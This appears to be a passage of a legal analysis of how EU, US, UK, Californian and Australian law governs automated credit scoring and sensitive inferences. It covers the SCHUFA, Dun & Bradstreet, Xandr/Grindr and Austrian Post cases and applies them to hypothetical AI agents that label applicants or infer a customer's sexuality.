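SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

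The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The Court held that the article applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. On the effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Computing the score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

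The GDPR requires whoever makes an automated decision to give the person meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA maintained that it had made no decision and so owed no explanation, but the bank that did make the decision generally did not know how SCHUFA had computed the score. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score as a decision. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Article 22 now binds the credit agency as well as the lender.

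The ruling threatened SCHUFA's business as well as its secrecy. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so the scoring was unlawful unless an exception covered it. The most likely exception was a 2017 German law with much the same conditions as the older scoring rule that Wachter and Mittelstadt cited. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this law was enough, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that court to decide.

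SCHUFA could therefore send the same score to two banks and be making a decision about the applicant at one but not at the other, depending on how heavily each bank relies on it. The Court did not specify how strong the reliance must be, and an agency cannot directly observe how its customers make lending decisions. But it can ask them how they use its scores and restrict that use by contract. It also sells the scores for banks to rely on, so it has reason to expect that they will.

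### The explanation a refused customer is owed

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that, contrary to the assessment, suggested her credit standing was very good.

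An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained itself properly, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided the company had done enough. CK challenged this decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. He thought she should receive the data used, the formula, the value she had been given for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. He also thought the company should list scores it had computed in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

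The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used in the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

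Such an explanation helps someone who wants to contest the refusal or improve her chances next time, but a company may be able to choose which change to mention. If age and address both lowered her score, the company would probably rather discuss the address. The duty to make clear which data it used limits this choice, but does not require the company to show that judging people by their address is reasonable. The right proposed by Wachter and Mittelstadt would require this.

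The company can no longer decide alone what to withhold as a trade secret. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Deciding case by case is fair in principle but slow in practice. In CK's dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, the Court's answer came more than five years after she had won her first ruling.

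The judgment also narrows the effect of *YS*, in which the Court let an authority withhold the reasoning behind a residence decision. A person can now obtain the reasoning behind a conclusion about her if the conclusion is, or leads to, an automated decision with a significant effect. If an agent infers that its user is short of money and only recommends a cheaper film ticket, she can ask to see the inference but probably has no right to the reasoning behind it.

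### American credit law

In the United States, legal protection depends more on what the information is for. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates "consumer reports". An inferred financial trait counts as one if it meets three conditions. A consumer reporting agency must communicate it to someone else. It must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life. Finally, someone must use it, expect to use it or have collected it to help decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other benefits. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports.

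The definition of a consumer report covers conclusions as well as recorded facts, so a company cannot avoid the Act by calling its product a prediction. But a lender that draws its own conclusion from an applicant's bank statement and does not share that conclusion has not produced a consumer report. The Act also exempts a company that reports only its own dealings with a customer, such as her late payments.

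A disclaimer does not necessarily protect a company. Spokeo, a website that compiled profiles of people from many sources, marketed them to recruiters. It later changed its terms to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use the profiles for recruiting. The Federal Trade Commission argued that Spokeo had done too little to enforce that restriction, and in 2012 the company paid $800,000 to settle.

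The Act is harder to apply when a data broker sells a list of people in financial trouble for advertising. In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating brokers' sales of certain financial data, including income, as consumer reports regardless of how the buyer intended to use the data. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

A consumer reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and must normally investigate a dispute within 30 days. These duties work well when a report lists somebody else's payday loan as the applicant's, but less well when it predicts that she is likely to miss payments. The agency can reply that the prediction was sound even if she later pays on time.

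If a lender refuses an applicant wholly or partly because of a consumer report, it must tell her so, name the agency that supplied it, and explain that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. It must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered the score. Finally, the lender must say that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, which is close to the defence SCHUFA tried in Germany.

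The United States deals with the resulting gap by making the lender explain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific main reasons if she asks, or tell her that she can ask. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. A lender that buys a score therefore needs to know enough about it to give reasons, whereas the CJEU made the agency responsible for explaining.

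### Proxies for protected traits

The same Act bans lending discrimination on grounds including race, religion, sex, marital status and age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance. A lender may consider how large and secure that income is, but may not reject someone just because she receives benefits. An agent that labels applicants poor risks whenever it sees a benefit payment would expose the lender to a claim, even though the label is only about money.

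The regulation bars lenders from assuming, or using statistics to predict, that a group of people will have children and lose income as a result. A bank could not lawfully use a pregnancy score like Target's in its lending model on the theory that new mothers earn less.

Proxies are harder to deal with because no protected trait appears in the data. Suppose a model lowers the scores of people who shop at halal butchers. If the lender chose that feature to exclude Muslims, it has discriminated intentionally. If the model found the pattern by itself, an applicant would traditionally rely on disparate impact. Under that theory, a neutral practice is unlawful if it falls much more heavily on a protected group and the lender either has no business need for it or could meet that need in a less harmful way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact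 from its regulation, which would leave mainly the intentional cases. It would then be much harder to challenge an agent that picks up proxies nobody chose.

Proxies can also be hard to detect without making more inferences. Outside mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, so regulators looking for discrimination have estimated it from surnames and addresses. Wrong estimates can hide part of a real gap, as in the hiring audit described earlier.

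### New rules on automated decisions

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the article with four new ones that took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Companies must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. In *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, Hogan Lovells counts this change among the most important departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

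The relaxation mainly helps companies that infer things about money. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that stricter rules remain for decisions that involve special category data. A British lender can therefore refuse someone automatically because a model infers that she is overstretched, without needing one of the EU's three exceptions. If the model inferred this partly from her monthly payments to a clinic, the stricter rules may apply. The lender might not know which rules apply unless it examines what data the model used.

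Businesses in California that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with new regulations from 1 January 2027, according to the state privacy agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (CPPA, 2025). Min, in *The ADM moment*, summarises the duties as notice before use, a chance to opt out or appeal to a human, and an explanation of the outcome. The regulations cover credit decisions, but California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal law on banks and credit reports already regulates, so the rules will probably matter less for an ordinary bank loan than the list of covered decisions suggests.

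A business can also avoid the Californian rules by involving a human in the decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information and have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who signs automated refusals without considering other information would not meet that standard.

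From 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use for significant decisions, and what kinds of decisions those are. The duty applies even if a human makes the decision, as long as the program's output is a key factor. *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), a consultation paper by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, gives the example of a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline so that staff can decide whom to help first. The duty would not apply to a spreadsheet that only calculates a caller's age.

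The Australian duty falls on the organisation that arranged for the program to help make its decisions, not on a company that merely runs the software for others. In a case like SCHUFA's, the bank would have to disclose its use of scores. The applicant would gain little, because the duty gives her no right to an individual notice, an explanation or a challenge. OAIC contrasts this duty with a Western Australian law, in force since July 2026, which requires the bodies it covers to notify people and let them ask for human intervention.

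Min argues that privacy law will govern AI agents better than laws written for AI, because AI laws mostly require checks before systems enter the market, while privacy law applies each time someone processes personal data. Credit scoring supports this argument because a lender can start relying more heavily on a score long after the system's release, and a check before release would not reveal that change.

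### An agent that reports financial difficulty

Suppose a German lender subscribes to a service whose AI agent reads applicants' bank statements. The agent detects a missed rent payment and a payday loan, and sends the lender's system the label "likely in financial difficulty". The company that provides the service decides how the agent assesses people, so it is a controller, as SCHUFA was.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, the company's liability under Article 22 depends on how strongly the lender relies on the label in practice. It matters little that the agent wrote a phrase instead of a number, or that the contract describes the label as advisory. No court has applied the ruling to an agent, and SCHUFA's scores were formal probabilities, but exempting labels written in words would leave the same gap in protection.

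Reliance is harder to measure than it looks. The Wiesbaden court's finding was that a low score nearly always led to a refusal. Two lenders could produce that pattern for different reasons:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the agent labels | 200 | 200 |
| Refused for failing the lender's own income check | 100 | 190 |
| Passed the income check but refused | 90 of 100 | 1 of 10 |
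| All labelled applicants refused | 190 (95%) | 191 (95.5%) |
| Refusal rate for unlabelled applicants who passed the check | 10% | 10% |

Lender A appears to rely heavily on the label, because applicants who pass its income check are nine times as likely to be refused if they have the label. At Lender B the label seems to make no difference, although ten applicants are too few to be sure. A regulator that looked only at the overall refusal rate would treat the two lenders alike. Regulators should therefore ask for the cases where the label conflicts with the lender's other evidence.

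If Lender A is the customer, the company behind the agent needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 and owes applicants an explanation. Lender A remains responsible for its own part in the refusal. The explanation must describe the procedure *actually applied*, which is difficult with a language model because the agent can always write a plausible reason for its label, but that reason may not be what produced it. A better method is to remove the payday loan from the statement, run the assessment many times and see how often the label changes. The company could then tell the applicant what would have changed the result, as the CJEU suggested in CK's case.

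The lender might use the label only to decide who receives advertisements for expensive loans. Article 22 could still apply, since EU guidelines cited by OAIC give almost the same example. Someone who is probably in financial difficulty and regularly sees such advertisements may take the loans and fall further into debt, so the advertisements can affect that person significantly even if most people would ignore them.

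In the United States, the label is probably a consumer report if the company regularly supplies such labels for a fee so that lenders can judge applicants, even if a particular lender gives it little weight. The company would then owe duties of accuracy in both Lender A's case and Lender B's, whereas in the EU only Lender A's reliance on the label would clearly trigger Article 22.

The developer's liability is less certain when a personal agent works for the applicant. She might ask it to find a cheaper loan, and it might tell a lender's system, unprompted, that she is struggling. The developer may have no contract with the lender and may not know how the lender uses the remark. The reasoning in SCHUFA could still apply to the developer if the lender relied on the remark, but that case concerned a business that sells scores to lenders. An American court might also hesitate to call the developer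 a consumer reporting agency if its agent had made such remarks only occasionally. The developer can reduce the risk by having the agent send only the figures that the applicant has agreed to share. If the lender then infers that she is in difficulty, the lender has made both the inference and the decision, and has the information it needs to explain them.

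## Xandr and Grindr: who answers when companies share revealing data

SCHUFA sold its own conclusions. Companies also share facts from which almost anyone could draw a sensitive conclusion, and each company in the chain may say that another was responsible for getting consent. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, rejected that defence on 2 October 2026. It fined the advertising company Xandr, now part of Microsoft, NOK 92 million (about €8.5 million) for processing data about Norwegian users of the dating app Grindr. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR under the European Economic Area agreement.

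### How an advertising auction spreads data

Real-time bidding is an automatic auction for the space where an advertisement will appear in an app or on a website. A supply-side platform sells the space for the app, and a demand-side platform bids for it on behalf of advertisers. Xandr did both. When someone in Norway opened Grindr, an auction involving Xandr would have gone roughly like this:

1. Grindr had space for an advertisement and sent out a request to fill it, together with data about the user.
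2. Xandr received the request, directly or through another advertising company, and offered the space to bidders. It passed on the user's data so that they could decide what to bid.
3. Demand-side platforms, including Xandr's own, checked the data against what their advertisers wanted and made offers.
4. The winner's advertisement appeared on the user's screen.

This takes a fraction of a second, and the losing bidders receive the data too. Datatilsynet said the data went through Xandr to "potentially thousands of actors", as quoted in *Norway fines Microsoft's Xandr NOK 92m over Grindr users' sensitive data* (Rijo, 2026). That describes how far the data could have travelled, not how many companies received any one user's data. Smaato, another company that ran auctions for Grindr, advertised access to more than 337 advertising networks and demand-side platforms, according to a complaint by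 the Norwegian Consumer Council (2020).

The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) reports that Datatilsynet found Xandr had processed at least people's advertising identifiers, their IP addresses and the fact that they were using Grindr. An advertising identifier is a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps, and an IP address identifies an internet connection. Neither contains a name, but a bidder that had already seen the same identifier in a shopping app could add "uses Grindr" to what it knew about that shopper, which might include their name.

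The words "at least" probably reflect gaps in the evidence. The technical evidence came from tests that the security firm mnemonic ran for the Consumer Council in the second half of 2019. Xandr's records were incomplete because it had deleted documents about how it handled data on Grindr's users, although it knew that the authority was investigating it, according to the decision as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*.

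### Why using the app was enough

Although none of these data stated anyone's sexual orientation, Datatilsynet treated the fact that someone used Grindr as data concerning sexual orientation, which is consistent with the CJEU's rulings on indirect disclosure. Grindr is a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, so a bidder can infer much more about a user from its name than from the name of a weather app.

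Not every Grindr user is gay. Some are bisexual, which is also a sexual orientation, but others may be straight trans women, journalists, or people who installed the app out of curiosity. In an earlier case against Grindr itself, Datatilsynet still considered that being a user "strongly indicates" that someone belongs to a sexual minority, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA imposes fine against Grindr LLC*. The authority did not need to be right about each person, because under the CJEU's rulings a likely inference is enough, even if it turns out to be false. A straight journalist whom an advertiser takes for gay may suffer the same discrimination as a gay man.

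A Norwegian appeal court agreed that information about the use of Grindr is special category data, as MLex's *Grindr's Norwegian GDPR appeal fails as court upholds data disclosure fine* (2025) reports. PPC Land rightly comments that marketing an app to a particular community supports inferences about its users. But Grindr is an easy case, and the ruling gives much less guidance on, for example, a recipe app that happens to be popular with Muslims.

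### The earlier case against Grindr

Xandr had not asked Grindr's users for consent, so it depended on the consent Grindr had collected. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, had already found that consent invalid. In December 2021 it fined Grindr NOK 65 million for disclosing users' data to advertising partners, including Xandr, without a valid legal basis (Norwegian Data Protection Authority, 2021). According to noyb, it had originally proposed a fine of NOK 100 million.

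Consent under the GDPR has to be a free choice. JURIST's *Norway data authority fines Grindr €6.4M over illegal data sharing* (2021) explains that people could not use Grindr unless they agreed to let it share their data with advertisers, which a dating service does not need to do. They could withdraw consent only by paying for a subscription. Grindr also did not properly inform them about the sharing.

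Grindr had told users how to opt out in their phone's settings. Datatilsynet's preliminary view was that this did not satisfy the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires a controller to be able to show that it follows the rules. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2021) wanted Datatilsynet to go further, arguing that Grindr had no technical way to ensure that the companies receiving the data knew about a user's choice and respected it.

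Grindr lost all three of its appeals. Norway's Privacy Appeals Board upheld the fine in September 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Oslo District Court did the same in 2024. The Borgarting Court of Appeal dismissed the third appeal in October 2025, rejecting the argument that other companies behaved the same way. PPC Land reports that the judges thought widespread violations made a deterrent fine more necessary. Grindr did not appeal again, so the fine stands, according to the law firm CMS.

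### "We followed instructions"

Xandr told Datatilsynet that it had only followed Grindr's instructions, and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent. According to Digi.no's *Datatilsynet gir Microsoft-selskap rekordbot* (2026), Xandr also said it had believed that Grindr had users' consent. If Xandr only followed instructions, it was a processor, and Grindr, as controller, was responsible for having a legal ground. If Xandr was a controller but honestly believed that users had consented, it might still hope to avoid a fine.

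Datatilsynet rejected the first defence because Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. It held that Xandr was a joint controller with Grindr as both a supply-side and a demand-side platform. Xandr's account is particularly hard to reconcile with its demand-side role, in which it helped advertisers decide how much to bid for a Grindr user's attention. It was working for the advertisers in that role, and Grindr could hardly have been instructing it. The authority also discussed how Xandr used data to improve its own platform, but redacted part of that discussion in the published copy.

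Xandr also could not transfer its duties to Grindr by contract, because a company's role depends on what it actually decides, whatever role the documents give it. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2020) had relied on the same principle in its complaint about MoPub, an advertising business that Twitter owned. Twitter named its Irish subsidiary as the controller, but the Council argued that the American parent made all the decisions.

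On the second defence, Datatilsynet held that "accountability cannot be outsourced". Each joint controller must verify for itself that the consent is valid and that it covers its own processing. These checks are separate because a user might freely agree to let Grindr use his data to show him advertisements without agreeing to let Xandr send that data to hundreds of bidders. His consent could also be invalid because he could not refuse, even if the form named Xandr and described the auction accurately. Finn Myrstad, the Consumer Council's policy director, says in its statement *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint* (Kaldestad, 2026) that none of Grindr's users would even have known that Xandr existed. If he is right, their consent can hardly have covered what Xandr did.

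An authority can fine a controller only if the controller broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Datatilsynet found that Xandr had been at least negligent, since it had done nothing to ensure that the consent was valid. Xandr could have checked simply by installing Grindr and seeing that the app would not open unless the user agreed to the sharing.

An advertising exchange could fairly object that it deals with far too many apps to examine each one's consent form. The Consumer Council's director, Mette Fossum, finds it hard to see how the present system of surveillance-based advertising can be lawful if every company that receives the data must make sure the consent is valid. Her organisation brought the complaint and has long opposed that system, but the difficulty is real. Exchanges could reduce it by first checking the apps whose names alone are revealing, such as those for dating,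 illness or prayer. They could also leave the app's name out of what they send to bidders, although advertisers would probably pay less for the space.

Microsoft replied that the case concerned events before it bought Xandr, and that the interpretation of legal standards has developed since then. The second point has some merit, because the CJEU did not confirm until 2022 that data "concerning" sexual orientation include data that disclose it indirectly. But the GDPR has always required consent to be freely given, and a gay dating app is a very clear example of indirect disclosure.

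### The fine and a possible appeal

Datatilsynet examined the period from 20 July 2018, when the GDPR took effect in Norway, to 7 April 2020. It did not assess the new consent system that Grindr introduced the next day.

The maximum fine for these breaches is €20 million or 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Datatilsynet used Xandr's turnover, not that of its owner, Microsoft, so the maximum was €20 million. The published decision redacts Xandr's turnover, but it cannot have been above €500 million, because 4% of a higher figure would have exceeded €20 million. Using Microsoft's turnover would have raised the limit to billions of euros. The fine was more than 40% of the maximum, which was large for Xandr but trivial for Microsoft.

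The authority increased the fine because of the sensitivity of the data, the length of the infringement and Xandr's direct financial benefit, which it called "a major factor", among other factors. It then reduced the fine because the case had taken so long. The complaint had arrived on 14 January 2020, 2,453 days before the decision. Rijo (2026), in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*, found three gaps in the authority's list of correspondence, totalling 1,702 days, with no recorded steps. The list does not cover internal work, so the authority may have been working on the case during those gaps. Rijo also notes that the appeals board had already stopped giving discounts for such delays.

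Xandr had three weeks to appeal to the board that had ruled against Grindr. Microsoft told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that it was reviewing the decision, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Norveç, kişisel verileri izinsiz paylaşan Microsoft'un reklam platformu Xandr'e para cezası verdi* (2026). By early December 2026, the press did not appear to have reported whether Xandr had appealed. noyb, which helped to bring the complaint, calls the decision a valuable precedent for similar cases in *Privacy win* (2026). The decision does not bind authorities in other countries, but they may find its reasoning persuasive, particularly as the Norwegian courts have already upheld the fine on Grindr.

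### From an advertising chain to an agent's suppliers

An AI agent often depends on a similar chain of companies. One provides the model, another deploys it in a product, and others supply its tools. Suppose a travel company runs an agent on another firm's model. From a customer's messages and past trips, the agent infers that he is gay, and it searches a hotel vendor's tool for "gay-friendly hotels in Lisbon". The request includes a customer number.

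The hotel vendor is in much the same position as Xandr. It has a revealing fact attached to an identifier, and it does not matter that it lacks the customer's name or never asked about anyone's sexuality. If it only returns a list of hotels on the travel company's instructions, it is probably a processor. If it also keeps the search to sell advertising, it has chosen its own purpose and would need to verify that the customer's consent covers this. A contractual promise from the travel company that it has all necessary consents would not be enough. The model provider would face the same question if it kept the conversation to train its next model.

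Negligence would be harder to prove against the vendor than against Xandr. Xandr could tell from the app's name that every request from Grindr would be revealing. The vendor receives mostly ordinary searches and cannot know in advance which agent will send it something sensitive. It could limit the risk by accepting only dates, a city and a price range, but then the customer might not get the hotel he wants.

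The decision helps least with the inference itself, because Grindr and Xandr only passed on a fact that the user had created by opening the app. Here the agent drew the conclusion, perhaps without anyone at the travel company or the model provider wanting it to, and Datatilsynet did not have to consider who is responsible for that. A bidder that reads "uses Grindr" can also judge how much this proves, but the vendor sees only the agent's request. It cannot tell whether the agent had good reason to infer that the customer was gay, and checking his consent would not reveal that the agent was wrong.

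Evidence would also be hard to get. The tests by mnemonic could detect data that left a phone, but an agent may draw and store a conclusion entirely on a company's servers. Researchers can learn what an agent tends to infer by testing it with made-up users, as Jarin and colleagues did in their audit of agents' memory. But to find out what it inferred about a particular customer, a regulator would need the company's records, which the company might have deleted, as Xandr did.

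## Austrian Post: compensation for a guess about politics

A fine such as Xandr's goes to the state, not to the people whose data the company misused. Article 82 of the GDPR lets those people claim compensation. The leading case on that article concerns Austrian Post, which inferred a man's politics but never passed the inference on.

Austrian Post sold addresses to advertisers as well as delivering letters. From 2017 it also estimated how interested Austrians would be in advertising from each of five political parties. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, explains the method in *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021). Polling firms ran anonymous surveys that asked people about their interest in party advertising and their age, education, income and place of residence. The company used the answers and regional election results to calculate the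 likely interest of each "marketing group" of similar people. It then assigned named individuals to the groups and gave each person their group's rating for each party, from "very low" to "very high".

An Austrian lawyer, called UI in the judgment, asked Austrian Post for his data and found that it had given him a high affinity with the Freedom Party (FPÖ), a right-wing populist party. The company had not sold this rating, because he had joined a list of people who refuse advertising. UI was still insulted. According to the Austrian consumer association VKI (2023), he called the label shameful and damaging to his reputation. He asked a court to order the company to stop and to award him €1,000.

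### A group average in one man's file

Austrian Post argued that the ratings were not personal data. It said each rating described an anonymous group and was at most a guess about any member. It added that if such guesses were personal data, nobody could publish election results, since these also let people guess how a particular resident votes.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that information can be personal data whether or not it is accurate. It therefore made no difference that, as the company rightly pointed out, most people in a group rated "high" might have had no interest in the party. Austrian Post had attached a rating to each named person, whereas an election analysis names no voters. The court also distinguished the ratings from the legal analysis in *YS*, because a rating is the result of an assessment and describes the person.

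The company also argued that, under Article 9, a political opinion can be "revealed" only by something the person has done, and UI had done nothing political. Austria's Supreme Court rejected this argument in UI's case in April 2021. Article 9 is meant to prevent discrimination, and people can discriminate against someone for an opinion they only assume that person holds. The rating was therefore special category data and, as CMS reports, the processing was unlawful because UI had not given explicit consent. The ruling came more than a year before the CJEU's judgment on the Lithuanian declarations.

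The administrative court adopted this reasoning and added that low ratings also count, because rejecting a party, or being indifferent to all of them, is a political attitude too. In the court's view, it was enough that an average, objective reader could recognise the opinion from the data. The CJEU has neither adopted nor rejected this standard.

The Supreme Court also accepted that data do not become sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them. It did not have to decide whether UI's address and sex were special category data when the company used them to infer his politics.

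The administrative court did not consult the CJEU because it thought the law was clear, and the Supreme Court referred only questions about compensation. The CJEU therefore never ruled on how to classify the rating.

### Infringement, damage and a causal link

UI had won his order against the company, and the Supreme Court confirmed it. But the lower courts had refused him compensation, because Austrian law required harm of a certain seriousness and they thought his feelings were not serious enough.

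In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that a claimant must prove an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. An infringement alone is not enough, because Article 82 mentions damage separately, which would be pointless if every infringement counted as damage. The Court also compared compensation with the GDPR's other remedies. A person can complain to a data protection authority, and the authority can fine a company, even if nobody has suffered damage. Fines punish the company, but compensation makes good a loss, so someone who was indifferent to his FPÖ rating, or pleased with it, has nothing to be compensated for.

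The Court then rejected the Austrian threshold because Article 82 does not contain one, the GDPR's preamble calls for a broad reading of "damage", and judges in different countries would set it at different levels. A claimant must still show that the consequences he complains of amount to damage.

Two Austrian legal scholars, Spitzer and Perner (2023), complained that courts would now have to decide whether a trivial upset is no damage or damage worth five euros. The complaint is fair. A court that thinks a claim is petty can still reject it by finding that the claimant has proved no damage, so countries may continue to differ in how they treat minor claims.

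The CJEU also left the amount of compensation to national law. Those rules must not be less favourable than the rules for similar domestic claims, or make it practically impossible to get compensation. The award must cover all of the damage, but it does not have to punish the company.

Before the judgment, Schrems suggested in *Legal Analysis* that courts could value such harm the way Austrian courts value the pain of a broken bone. They use tables based on an average person, so the award does not depend on how much distress a claimant shows. He saw no reason to make people in data protection cases display their distress in court, and he expected awards would usually be no more than a couple of hundred euros. The regional court in Feldkirch had once awarded €800 over the same kind of party rating, as datenrecht.ch notes, but an appeal court overturned that award in 2020.

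### Fear, annoyance and loss of control

UI was upset to learn what the company had written about him. Most later cases concerned data that had reached someone else, and in them the courts have gradually defined which feelings can be compensated.

The CJEU held in 2024 that when someone seeks compensation because she fears a third party will misuse her data, the national court must check that the fear is well founded in her circumstances, because alleging it is not enough. It also held that year that losing control of one's data can itself be damage, even if nobody has misused the data.

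In September 2025, the Court ruled in the case of a job applicant whose details the bank Quirin Privatbank had sent to the wrong person. He felt humiliated that someone in his industry knew about his failed salary negotiations, according to heise online's *Job application data breach*. The Court accepted that fear and annoyance can be damage if the claimant demonstrates both the feelings and their negative consequences, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non material damages under the GDPR* explains. The Court also held that the seriousness of the company's fault must not affect the amount of compensation. A developer would therefore owe the same amount for an agent's unlawful sensitive inference no matter how hard it had tried to prevent such inferences.

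German courts have had to apply these rulings to large numbers of claims. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice considered claims by users of a music streaming service whose data had appeared on the darknet, and repeated its view that mere loss of control is damage, according to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026). Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a higher regional court rejected a broad claim of lost control over unwanted marketing, holding that the claimant had to show a concrete negative effect. The two outcomes are compatible if exposing data to criminals is a much clearer loss of control than sending someone an unwelcome advertisement.

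"Loss of control" describes an inference awkwardly, because UI never had the rating and did not know about it. He could reply that Article 9 gives him control over whether anyone records his politics at all, since the company needed his explicit consent. That seems the better view, but the rulings on lost control have mostly concerned data that people had supplied themselves.

The most useful recent ruling for someone trying to uncover a hidden inference is *Brillen Rottler*, of March 2026. A man subscribed to an optician's newsletter, asked the optician what data it held on him, and claimed compensation when it refused to answer. He had apparently done the same to many other companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company may refuse even a first request if it proves that the person made it only to create grounds for a compensation claim. A claimant also gets no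 compensation if his own conduct was the determining cause of the damage.

The ruling helps claimants who do not abuse the right of access. A wrongful refusal to disclose data can itself entitle them to compensation. So can uncertainty about whether a company has processed their data, if they prove that they actually suffered from it. A woman who asks a developer what its agent has inferred about her is using the right of access for its intended purpose, even if she later sues over what she finds.

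### What became of the fine

The Austrian data protection authority had meanwhile fined the company for the ratings, and for selling advertising using data on how often people received parcels and moved house. The case took almost seven years.

| Date | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The authority fined Austrian Post | €18 million |
| November 2020 | The Federal Administrative Court overturned the fine | None |
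| December 2024 | The same court reconsidered the case | €16 million |
| June 2026 | The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reduced the fine | €13 million |

The court that overturned the fine in 2020 agreed that the company had broken the law. It objected on formal grounds because the authority had not linked the offence to a natural person, according to Mondaq's *Developments in Austrian case law data privacy breaches and the GDPR*. The CJEU later ruled that authorities can fine companies directly, and CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Austria* (2026) gives that ruling as the background to the fine's return.

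The company had asked its data protection staff to check the ratings. They wrongly concluded that the ratings were not personal data and so never considered Article 9. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof still found gross negligence but counted the check in the company's favour (*RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007*, 2026). Fault can therefore affect a fine, but not the compensation owed to an individual. A developer that now argued that its agent's conclusions were "only probabilities" would have less of an excuse, because the Austrian courts have repeatedly rejected that argument.

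GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* reports that the court used the whole group's turnover as its benchmark, unlike Norway's authority in the Xandr case.

Austrian Post had rated about 2.2 million people, so the fine was roughly €6 per person. If 13,000 of them, or 0.6%, had each won the €1,000 that UI wanted, the damages would have equalled the fine. But few people will go to court alone for a few hundred euros, so private claims seriously threaten a company mainly when many people can sue together. CMS reports that such actions are becoming more common in Austria.

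### Defamation

Defamation law protects a person's reputation, so someone may have a claim if a false conclusion about them reaches other people. Schrems compares UI's rating to being called a Nazi in public, and thinks that a list compiled by the postal service may do more harm because it looks like a factual assessment. But nobody outside Austrian Post had seen the rating, so Article 82 was useful to UI because it does not require disclosure to others.

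The false statement must also harm the person's reputation, and English law requires that harm to be serious. A false report that someone cannot pay her debts could easily meet that standard, but one that she is pregnant might not, even if she loses a job because of it.

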